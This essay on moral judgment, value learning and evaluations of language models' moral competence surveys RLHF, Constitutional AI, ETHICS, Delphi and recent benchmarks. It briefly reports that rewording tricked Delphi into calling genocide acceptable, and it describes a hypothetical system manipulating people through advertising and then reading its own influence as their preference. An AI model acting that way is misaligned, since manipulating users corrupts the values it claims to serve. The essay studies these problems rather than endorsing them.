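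Participants sometimes described their own acts as immoral, as one would expect if they had known better but lacked the motivation to act on it. (Psychopathic offenders seem to be a more extreme example.) But some participants may have judged their acts wrong only afterwards. Self-reports also miss self-serving reinterpretation, because someone who has convinced herself that a lie was harmless won't report it as immoral. People who had done something good earlier in the day were somewhat more likely to do something bad later, perhaps because they felt they had earned it.

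### Is conduct only performance?

A defender of moral grammar can accept all these gaps between judgment and conduct because her theory is about judgment. A burglar who locks his own door knows what theft is, even though he steals. On this view, conduct belongs to performance and is not evidence about competence.

The defence works against much of the evidence, because many of these experiments never asked for a moral judgment about the act. People in the studies of shocks said what they would do, not what was right. Colman and colleagues criticize the mouse experiment for this omission. In Mikhail's model, it is permissible for Denise either to turn the trolley or to leave it alone, so a student who expects to leave the button alone and then presses it may have followed his principles both times, even though he predicted wrongly. The two kinds of question can also get different answers.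 *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that adding a detailed story to a dilemma made people more willing to choose the sacrifice but did not change whether they judged it acceptable.

If a defender of innate moral competence dismisses all conduct as performance, no act could count against her account. She needs to say what stops people from following a moral principle, so that researchers can remove that obstacle. If greed makes people break a principle against harming strangers, they should follow it when they have nothing to gain. If they break it even then, feel no discomfort, make no excuses and never blame anyone else for doing the same, the principle affects only their answers to questionnaires, and it would be hard to maintain that it is part of their moral competence.

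Batson's participants do not fit that description, because they were alone with the coin, and those who tossed it apparently wanted to feel that they had been fair. In the mouse experiment too, students who had approved of sacrifices in the ordinary dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision, even though their judgments did not clearly predict what they decided.

A 2015 experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman, also about orphans' meals, is harder to reconcile with the defence. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. More people judged the click permissible than the drag, as in the Switch and Footbridge cases, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people did each. Participants had nothing to gain, so greed cannot explain this result. In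 the experiment with human shocks, physical closeness to the people at risk likewise had no significant effect on choices.

Colman and colleagues warn that the result does not prove that the two rates were equal, and they also found that judgments of rightness were related to conduct. Dragging a photograph is very different from pushing a man. A better test would record both a judgment and an act from the same people, with a real harm and nothing for them to gain. If most of those who called the act forbidden did it anyway and showed no sign of conflict, that would be strong evidence against the defence.

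A defender might answer that the principle governs how people judge others. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that moral judgments are worth studying even where they do not match conduct, because people constantly judge one another. Jackendoff's view that the purpose of moral competence is to judge people also fits this reply. But the defender would then have to give up the assumption that the principle also guides people's own choices, and a learner could not use it to infer what people want for themselves.

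### When words and conduct disagree

Ingrid is an ethics professor who says it is wrong to eat beef but eats it twice a week. A cook planning the menu for her department wants to know what she values. Her judgment suggests leaving beef off the menu, but her conduct suggests serving it.

Conduct has one clear advantage over statements as evidence of what people value: Ingrid can say that eating beef is wrong without giving up the pleasure of eating it, and so can people who care little about animals. But her choice of dinner reflects many motives. She may have picked the beef because she was hungry and could smell it, even if she thinks the animal's suffering matters. If she means what she says, her statement is evidence of her moral judgment apart from those other motives.

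The cook can learn more by finding out how Ingrid behaves in other situations.

| Explanation | What else one would expect | Best guide to her values |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motivation | She feels guilty, and orders lentils when she has to choose a week ahead | Her judgment |
| Self-serving reinterpretation | She says her own beef came from a happy cow, but rejects this excuse from a colleague | Her judgment of the colleague |
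| An incomplete question | She says beef is acceptable for people with anaemia, which she has | Her answer to a fuller question |
| Empty words | She orders beef a week ahead too, and feels no guilt | Her conduct |

Ordering lentils a week ahead is also conduct, so the cook does not simply have to choose between Ingrid's words and her deeds. Some of her choices are better evidence than others because she makes them when she is less tempted. But a choice made in advance is not always wiser, since she may forget how tired she will be and how much she will want a proper meal.

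Sometimes conduct is the better guide even when a person sincerely believes he has done wrong. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck thinks he ought to report his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he gets the chance to do so, he lies to protect Jim instead, and then feels guilty. A learner that relied on Huck's stated judgment would conclude that he should have turned Jim in. Huck's conduct shows how much he cares about Jim, and it is right, although he followed no principle he could have defended.

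## Inferring values from judgments: what a learner must assume

Most readers trust Huck's conduct over his stated judgment because they already have views about slavery and friendship. In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people value from their judgments, choices or other behaviour, so that it can act on those values. The system has no views about slavery or friendship to start from, so its designers have to give it an error model, which is an assumption about how the judgments people express differ from their values.

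### One survey, several conclusions

Suppose a hospital asks the public whether a doctor may warn a patient's sister about a hereditary disease when the patient has refused permission. Half the people get this question first, and 60% of them approve. The other half get it after a question about a doctor who gossips about his patients at parties, and 45% of them approve.

In a simple model, the answers depend on a value, *v*, and on the circumstances of asking, *b*:

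logit P(approve) = *v* + *b*

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero when half the people approve, positive when more do and negative when fewer do. Here *v* is how far the group leans towards approval, and *b* is the effect of question order. An approval rate of 60% has a logit of 0.41, and 45% has a logit of −0.20, so the two values of *b* differ by 0.61. A larger survey would measure that difference more precisely, but no survey of this kind can determine *v*.

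| Assumption | *b* when first | *b* when second | *v* | Approval without distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking it first causes no distortion | 0 | −0.61 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Asking it second causes no distortion | 0.61 | 0 | −0.20 | 45% |
| The two orders push equally far in opposite directions | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Both orders push people towards approval | 1.00 | 0.39 | −0.59 | 36% |

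All four rows fit the answers perfectly. If the hospital follows the majority, its doctors can warn the sister under the first assumption but must keep quiet under the second. Both assumptions are defensible, because the story about gossip may make people suspicious of any disclosure or may remind them of what a patient loses when a doctor talks.

Economists who study choices face a similar problem. A person's choices reveal only the differences between the values of her options, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so researchers need further assumptions, such as a fixed value for one option in each situation. Differences are often enough to predict what someone will choose, but the hospital needs to know whether *v* is above or below zero, and it cannot learn that from the difference between the two orders.

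### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is much more general, so a better model of the survey would not solve it. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which includes all her skill and biases and turns those scores into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A man who eats cake every day may love cake and be good at getting it, or hate cake and be extremely bad at avoiding it.

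Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three very short explanations fit anyone's behaviour:

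- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and she always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst option.

These explanations are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and they are useless. The second, for example, implies that a woman who dials a wrong number wanted to reach a stranger. Designers could exclude these three by hand, but others of the same kind would remain.

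A learner also cannot determine the sign of the reward function from behaviour alone. The explanation of human behaviour that we consider correct has a reversed version, in which every score is reversed and the planner pursues low scores instead of high ones. This version predicts the same behaviour, and its program is about as long. Applied to moral judgments, the reversed explanation is that people value cruelty and always say the opposite of what they think. A learner that accepted it would work against everything people care about.

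Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable explanation is more complex than the three short ones, because it must specify the strength of every human bias. Their evidence for this is weaker. A correct account of how a cell works is also long, but there may be no shorter account that fits the facts. The argument about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. This argument resembles the one from the poverty of the stimulus, and it too leaves open whether any distinctly moral knowledge is innate, because an assumption such as "people usually try to get what they want" may belong to a general understanding of action.

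### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Looking at how a person reaches her decision can narrow the possibilities. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, which are in her favour. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see that Alice had calculated from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we could infer that she wanted the money.

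Psychological experiments offer similar evidence about moral judgment, but to use it, we have to decide which parts of the judgment process express a person's values. If Frank's push sets off an emotional alarm, the alarm may be a bias, or it may be how people register something they care about.

Designers could also label some examples for the learner. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for this approach. In the optimistic one, a few labels, such as "this effect of an irrelevant number is a bias", are enough for an algorithm to tell biases from preferences, and it can then learn much more from novels and psychology papers. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong points out that the moral preference for purity reuses some of the machinery of disgust. Labeling the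 effect of an irrelevant number as a bias will not help an algorithm decide whether someone who condemns eating a dead pet is expressing a value or a bias. Reading more psychology may not help either, because an algorithm can predict what psychologists will write about bias without using it to interpret anyone's preferences.

In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people approve of with what they do, since the two may have different biases. This could reduce the number of labels designers need. But as with Ingrid and her beef, a learner can't tell from a gap between words and conduct which is distorted.

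A learner can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a person's choices but not their results. Suppose Omar remembers a quarter of his bad meals as good. If 60% of a restaurant's meals are good, he will think 70% are (0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4). An observer who sees only where he eats cannot distinguish him from an unbiased diner in a town with better restaurants, however long they watch.

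The result is different for confirmation bias. Suppose that the more Omar likes a restaurant, the more he discounts a bad meal there. If the observer arranges a long run of bad meals at his favourite restaurant, Omar will keep going back, whereas an unbiased diner would give up on it. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a test can reveal the bias within a limited number of rounds if the person starts out confident enough and learns and chooses as their model assumes. So an intervention can detect a bias that researchers have already described, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a bias.

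*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes, more hopefully, that the values behind a choice "can be recovered from the choice itself". This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the method starts from a model of how values lead to choices. If that model is roughly right, the method can recover a great deal.

Developers rely on such models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of outputs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that describes people's preferences badly can lead to a poor estimate of what they value. The paper investigates whether researchers can instead influence people to express their preferences the way the model assumes. That could make answers easier to interpret, but in the hospital survey, someone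 would first have to decide which way of answering is undistorted.

### What a theory of moral competence would supply

A correct theory of moral competence would help a learner by limiting the rules it has to consider. Suppose an act has ten features that are each present or absent, such as whether the victim consented. That gives 1,024 combinations. If any set of them could be the forbidden ones, the learner would have to ask about every combination. If it knew that a single rule forbids all acts with some particular feature or pair of features (counting the absence of consent as a feature), fewer than 20 well-chosen questions would be enough, as long as every answer was correct.

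Values may also have a structure beyond rules about acts. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that we can infer some of a person's values from their other values, because people value many things as means to something else. For example, if a woman values her flu vaccination, she probably values staying well, and a learner can predict that she will also want clean drinking water. This structure helps the learner, but it belongs to practical reasoning in general, so it is not evidence for moral nativism.

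The theory would also help with the error model. Mikhail's rules depend on causes, intentions and consent, not on the order of a survey's questions. So if his theory is right, the gap between 60% and 45% reflects performance rather than competence. But the theory shows which order to trust only if it also gives a verdict on the doctor. If theorists developed the rules by fitting them to people's answers, they had to decide which answers to trust before they had the theory.

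Finally, the theory could justify discarding some data, such as verdicts from people who misremember who consented to an operation, provided there is independent evidence of the mistake.

Even a complete theory would have three limits. It would not show that the principles are correct, since they might include a bias against outsiders. If the principles have parameters, the learner would still need local evidence of how each community has set them. The theory would also not answer questions outside its scope, just as Mikhail's rules don't cover dividing a cake or throwing a dog under a trolley. These limits also apply to *Building Morality* (Barr, 2017), an undergraduate thesis that proposes building a version of Mikhail's moral faculty into an AI system so that it can learn human-like morality, which could include human-like prejudice.

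### What each position on innateness would mean

The positions on innateness differ in how much one person's answers can reveal about another's values.

If *fixed principles* is true, a learner can combine answers from all over the world. Once a Korean and a Brazilian agree about the facts, any remaining disagreement must be an error by at least one of them, and errors in different directions will cancel out. But if designers adopted this position and it was false, their system would treat every moral minority as people who had misapplied the majority's principles.

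If *principles with parameters* is right, a learner must pool answers from all communities to learn the shared principle, but keep them separate to estimate each community's settings. Suppose 90% of people in one country approve of hiring a brother over a better-qualified stranger, and 20% do in another. If four-fifths of the answers come from the first country, the combined approval rate is 76%, which describes neither country. Since nobody has specified the parameters, a learner would have to estimate how much communities differ, as the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues does. That method works whether or not the differences come from parameters.

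If people have *innate biases*, the learner can expect some feelings, such as an aversion to pushing people, to appear almost everywhere. Its designers must then decide whether such a feeling belongs in *v* or in *b*. Evidence that the feeling is innate does not settle this, because compassion and suspicion of strangers could both be innate.

If *general learning* is correct, judgments mainly reflect what people have seen, heard and felt in their own communities. A learner then needs data from each community, and new data as customs change. It also cannot correct anyone by appealing to a standard that all humans are born with. A person can still be wrong about the facts, or depart from principles she accepts, so the learner does not have to copy every answer. But it could learn a community's unjust rules as accurately as its just ones.

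A person may also have no stable value for the learner to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that a learner can't infer people's values from preference data when a choice is so hard that they have no preference. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may not rank Lisbon higher. Philosophers test for such cases by slightly improving one option. If she values the two cities exactly equally, the offer of a free breakfast in Barcelona should make her prefer Barcelona. If she still can't say which is better, a single score for each city can't describe how she values them.

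Similarly, the public may have no settled view of how to weigh the patient's confidentiality against the sister's health. In that case, there is no correct number to find in the table of values for *v*, and the compromise of 53% is made up. A learner could report that opinion is unsettled and leave the decision to a person who can be held accountable for it. If it acted on an estimate instead, it might attribute to the public an opinion that its own way of asking had created.

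Armstrong and Mindermann describe the related danger that a system trying to satisfy people may find it easier to change them. For instance, it could use manipulative advertising and then conclude from the sales that people love the product. If people had no earlier preference, it is harder to say what the manipulation overrode.

### Proposed targets

Designers must also choose a target, the judgments or values that the system should end up following. The simplest target is the judgments people actually give. A learner that copies them treats *b* as zero, so it also copies lapses and the effects of wording. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), researchers widely recognise that current methods treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences record what someone chose but not why. Suppose one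 person opposes warning the sister because the patient refused, and another because the disease has no treatment. If doctors discover a treatment, the second person may change her mind, but a system that stored only the two judgments could not predict this.

Averages and votes reduce the effect of individual lapses and give everyone some influence. People may accept a vote as fair even when they lose, which is a reason to use one for public decisions. But a vote does not remove an error that most voters share. Somebody also has to choose the voters and the question, and in the hospital survey, whoever sets the order of the questions decides which side wins.

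In 2004, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an idealised target called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would predict what people would choose if they were better informed, could think faster and were "more the people we wished we were", and would act on the desires that converge. This resembles a machine searching for wide reflective equilibrium for all of humanity. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay that proposes an alternative, objects that we do not know whether the process would converge, or whether it could converge on more than one result.

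The conditions can also conflict. Huck Finn feels guilty for protecting Jim, and the person he wishes he were would have turned Jim in. Greater knowledge might correct that wish, but the result would depend on which condition the system applies first. Its prediction would also be hard to check, because the people whose judgments it predicts do not exist.

The essay itself proposes defining human values by the moral intuitions that evolution gave us. One advantage is that evolutionary psychology also explains how these intuitions can err, since an instinct that worked on the savannah may mislead us in a modern city. The essay does not claim to establish moral truth, and it acknowledges that evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. For instance, they clearly condemn killing everyone but leave many other questions open.

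The difficulty is that this theory defines an error as a response that no longer helps us survive and reproduce. For example, the essay argues that giving moral weight to AI systems is maladaptive because we built them and they did not evolve. Even if that is true, an AI system's suffering might still matter if it could suffer. The same definition might also make it an error to adopt an unrelated child, but not to be biased against outsiders.

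### The moral graph and agreement on norms

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use people's own views about which values are better. They require an alignment target that people endorse and can inspect, that outsiders can't easily manipulate, and that gives specific guidance, including in new situations. The target should also reflect wiser values as more people take part. They argue that RLHF, as companies use it, relies on a small group of paid raters and is hard to inspect. They find short lists of principles too vague, citing the statement "The AI should be fun" from a public consultation.

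In their method, a chatbot interviews people about what they consider important in a particular situation, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It summarises each answer on a "values card". One card might describe helping her make her own choice, and another helping her find someone with more life experience. Participants then say which of two cards is wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a moral graph, a network in which each link runs from one value to another that people consider wiser.

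Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. Of the participants, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had named these people as experts.

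This target includes more of people's reasons than a simple vote, and the support for it is impressive given how divisive the questions were. But "wiser" is another human judgment, which can depend on wording and on what most people in a society take for granted. The chatbot also writes the cards, so it may influence the values it records. If most Americans shared a prejudice, they could all find the graph fair and still vote it to the top. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work.

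Contractualists hold that the right principles are those that people could agree on under fair conditions, as in Rawls's original position. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI, that a system follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could accept. For example, a medical assistant might keep patients' secrets even if its user would prefer otherwise. This approach does not require a single ranking of everything people value, so it suits a society whose members disagree. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that the norms of a role can also conflict with no common measure to compare them, as a doctor's duties to the patient and to the sister might. Agreement on a procedure for deciding hard cases could answer part of this objection, but designers would still have to make moral judgments about who takes part and what makes the conditions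 fair.

### Judging the robot or its engineers

Designers who want to follow public opinion must also decide what to ask the public about. In *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), Chen and Xie report an experiment in which 1,002 American adults read about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

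| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot much alike. They were stricter with the engineers than with the robot when the story did not mention its programmers. The gap was 13 points on whether they should do it, which is unlikely to be chance, and 8 points on whether it was permissible, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But people were about as strict with the robot as with the engineers when the story said that engineers had programmed it. So the experiment does not show that people hold designers to stricter rules than the machines they knowingly design. People seem to be stricter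 when reminded that somebody made the decision in advance.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to making it a standing policy, or they may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. The participants' comments offer little evidence that the second explains the verdicts on the engineers. Objections that robots lack moral agency appeared in only 5.6% of comments on the engineers, compared with 12.4% for the programmed robot and 7.6% for the robot without programmers. Chen and Xie used a language model to classify the comments and treat these figures as tentative.

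The two questions also produced different answers. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should be done anyway. A system that learned only what people consider permissible would therefore differ slightly from one that learned what they think should happen.

Developers surveying people about a real robot could get a more permissive answer by leaving out the engineers. If the difference is a framing effect, the more permissive answer is closer to what people value. But every real robot has designers, and a program applies to many future emergencies, so participants may have been responding to a morally relevant fact. A majority favoured diverting the train in all four versions, so a system that follows the majority would act the same way with either wording. On a question that divides people more evenly, a shift of ten points could reverse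 its decision.

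## AI systems trained on human moral judgments

Since about 2020, researchers have trained AI systems to predict what most people would say about a moral question. The early systems scored well on tests, but small changes in wording could reverse their predictions.

### ETHICS and Delphi

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled most of them, and the researchers dropped examples on which the labellers disagreed. This selection guaranteed much of the consensus, as it did with Rawls's considered judgments of 1951. The researchers trained language models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The best model scored about 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one, which left out examples that could be answered from superficial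 cues.

By 2022, Joshua Albrecht and his co-authors had prompted a language model to be more accurate than people on part of the ETHICS benchmark. However, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Albrecht's group could also flip such verdicts by rewording an example without changing its moral content. The models made basic moral errors that people rarely make.

Liwei Jiang and her colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI put a more ambitious system, Delphi, online in 2021. They had trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, compiled from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. Human raters accepted about 92% of its answers to test questions. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as acceptable, and killing it to please the child as wrong. But visitors soon found phrases that led to wrong answers. For example,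 Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if the question added that it would make everybody happy.

Jiang and her colleagues compared their method with the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, because both start from people's judgments of particular cases rather than a theory. The resemblance is loose, since Rawls wanted judgments from informed and impartial people who had looked into a real conflict, while Delphi was trained on judgments from crowdworkers and internet users who had read a sentence or a short story. Jiang and her colleagues also cited Mikhail's work on moral grammar, but Delphi lacked the explicit rules and act trees of his model. They acknowledged that examples alone were not enough and suggested combining them with explicit principles, as in reflective equilibrium.

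Kilov and colleagues make a more basic objection, using an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, so it would not count as good at arithmetic. Delphi likewise learned to predict what people say about an act, whether or not they are right.

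### What current models learn from

A chatbot's underlying model first learns to predict text, including moral arguments and verdicts. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, comparisons between answers, and written principles.

OpenAI described the use of comparisons in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. From these rankings, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each output a score, *r*. It treats the scores as related to people's choices in this way:

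P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, a rater should prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

This formula treats disagreement among raters as random error around one shared score, so it can't distinguish a rater with unusual values from a careless one. The contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. A single score also ranks all possible answers in order, even if the raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

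Written principles have since replaced some of these comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the developer Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of principles. The model then judged which of two answers better fitted a principle. These judgments replaced human comparisons about harmfulness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. In 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude. This document gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI also trains models on the text of its safety policies so that they can reason about the policies before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

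A company's employees decide much of what a model learns about values. *Governing AI through character*, an article on Anthropic's public texts, describes this as "moral compression", in which developers turn varied moral views and disagreements into a principle, a score or a ranked list that they can use in training. Because developers do not publish all their training data, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's answer to a dilemma comes from the public's judgments, the raters' or the company's. The answer is therefore poor evidence of what people in general think.

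### Agreement where people agree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) examines how far models reflect the range of human opinion. The researchers collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One user could afford to pay for his brother's graduate degree but had two children to support. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the posts so that tested models would be less likely to recognise them or side with the narrator, and kept only the 7% that no longer resembled posts from the forum. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, each with a reason.

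Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The study measured the gap between the percentage of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the percentage of times a model did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for GPT models. A "council" that drew its answers from all the models had the smallest gap, at 22 points.

When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models came close to matching them. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap between the models' verdicts and the commenters' rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the council. If people split evenly, a 34-point gap means that a model gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Chance doesn't explain most of this gap. With about 32 answers each from the model and the commenters, a perfect imitation would miss by about 10 points on an evenly divided question.

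The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and justice. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference is expected, because dozens of people with different lives will think of more considerations than one model asked dozens of times.

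When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with sets of values that people often mention on a topic, agreement with the human judgments improved by 64%, though the diversity of values rose by only 13%. The models did not simply lack the missing values, so developers could get a model to represent more views without teaching it new ones.

It is less clear that a model should match the split in human judgments. Suppose 45% of people would blame a man who refuses to pay for his brother's degree. A model that blamed 45% of the users who described this situation and reassured the rest would match public opinion, but it would treat users in the same situation differently. It would do better to tell each of them that people disagree and why. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since people contradict themselves most often on questions that divide opinion.

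### Moral performance and moral competence

A model can match the majority's moral judgments without taking account of what makes an act right or wrong. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). Their central distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university.

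Two chatbots can perform equally well on a moral question even though only one of them is morally competent. Suppose a nurse asks both whether she may show a patient's file to his employer, and both say no. The first refuses because the patient has not consented. The second says no to any question that contains the words "patient" and "file", so it would also stop her from showing the file to the patient's surgeon.

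Chomsky distinguished competence from performance to explain how a competent speaker can perform badly. Haas and colleagues use the same terms mainly for the opposite case, in which good performance hides a lack of competence. They also require that morally competent judgments be based on morally relevant considerations. A man who consistently judges people by their caste has moral competence in Chomsky's sense, because he has a system of principles, but not in theirs, because caste is not morally relevant.

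Their roadmap describes three obstacles to testing a model for moral competence. First, the model may be repeating answers from its training data, so testers need unfamiliar questions. Second, moral judgments depend on many considerations. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the verdict changes only with the relevant ones. Third, cultures differ, so a model with users worldwide may need tests specific to each culture.

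In such tests, models often change their answers when only irrelevant details change. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. A careful version of these tests would be much better evidence than a score on ETHICS, but testers must first decide which details are relevant, and they will sometimes disagree. If a model's verdict on Denise changes when the man on the side track is her brother, the change would be a failure under Mikhail's rules, but someone who believes in special duties to relatives might count it as a success.

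Some philosophers would not apply the term "moral competence" to language models at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, also thinks that current systems lack moral competence but believes future ones might have it.

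### Noticing what matters

Most tests of language models' moral competence use stories in which nearly every detail is morally relevant, so the models have less need to work out which details matter. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate this competence. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

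Kilov and colleagues tested this ability in two experiments. In the first, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published stories. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without being told who wrote them. They rated no model significantly worse than the human writers on any of the five tasks, and rated four of the six better at identifying relevant features.

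The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with irrelevant details and less moral language. This time, three models did significantly worse than people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly better. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy stories make models look more capable than they are.

The reversal was modest. In the first experiment, raters preferred the answer of GPT-4o, the best model at this task, to the human one an estimated 58% of the time. In the second, they preferred the answer of the worst model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an estimated 41% of the time. Unlike the old stories, the new ones contained distractions and could not have appeared in the training data, and either difference could explain the decline. The human answers were not typical, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each story. Raters also did not prefer professional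 philosophers' answers to those of the public, so they may have been unable to recognise good moral analysis.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) assess newer ones more favourably. Lazar also worked on the two more sceptical papers. Zhu and Lazar reanalysed *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases, each with a list of points, written by philosophers, that a good answer should make. Even leading models made only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison was unfair because a good answer need not mention every consideration. When they asked three leading models to write such lists themselves, the results included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, along with many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

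This is good evidence that models know what people consider relevant, but weaker evidence that they can pick out what matters most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, captured 86% of the human points, which is more than one of the three leading models did. A test on which a small model does as well as a leading one probably rewards long lists of common considerations. Zhu and Lazar themselves cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

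### Can the answers form a ranking?

A decision-maker who weighs moral considerations should be able to rank wrongs, which requires its choices to be transitive. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models' answers are transitive. They regard transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence.

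The researchers used one-sentence stories about violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The model read the stories in pairs and had to say which violation was morally worse. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The stories came in six groups, from most to least severe. Each group contained one violation of each principle, which makes 21 pairs per group. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices.

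A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a number. The researchers told the models to answer with only "1" or "2" and read off the probabilities of those two tokens. This let them estimate how often a model would choose each answer without asking the same question many times.

They compared each set with the three patterns that Regenwetter's group used for people: a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair, a single ranking followed at least 90% of the time, and a mixture of several rankings. The last column of the table shows the number of groups, out of six, in which a model gave the same ranking in both presentation orders or failed to give one in the same way in both.

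| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking, 90% | Mixture of rankings | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
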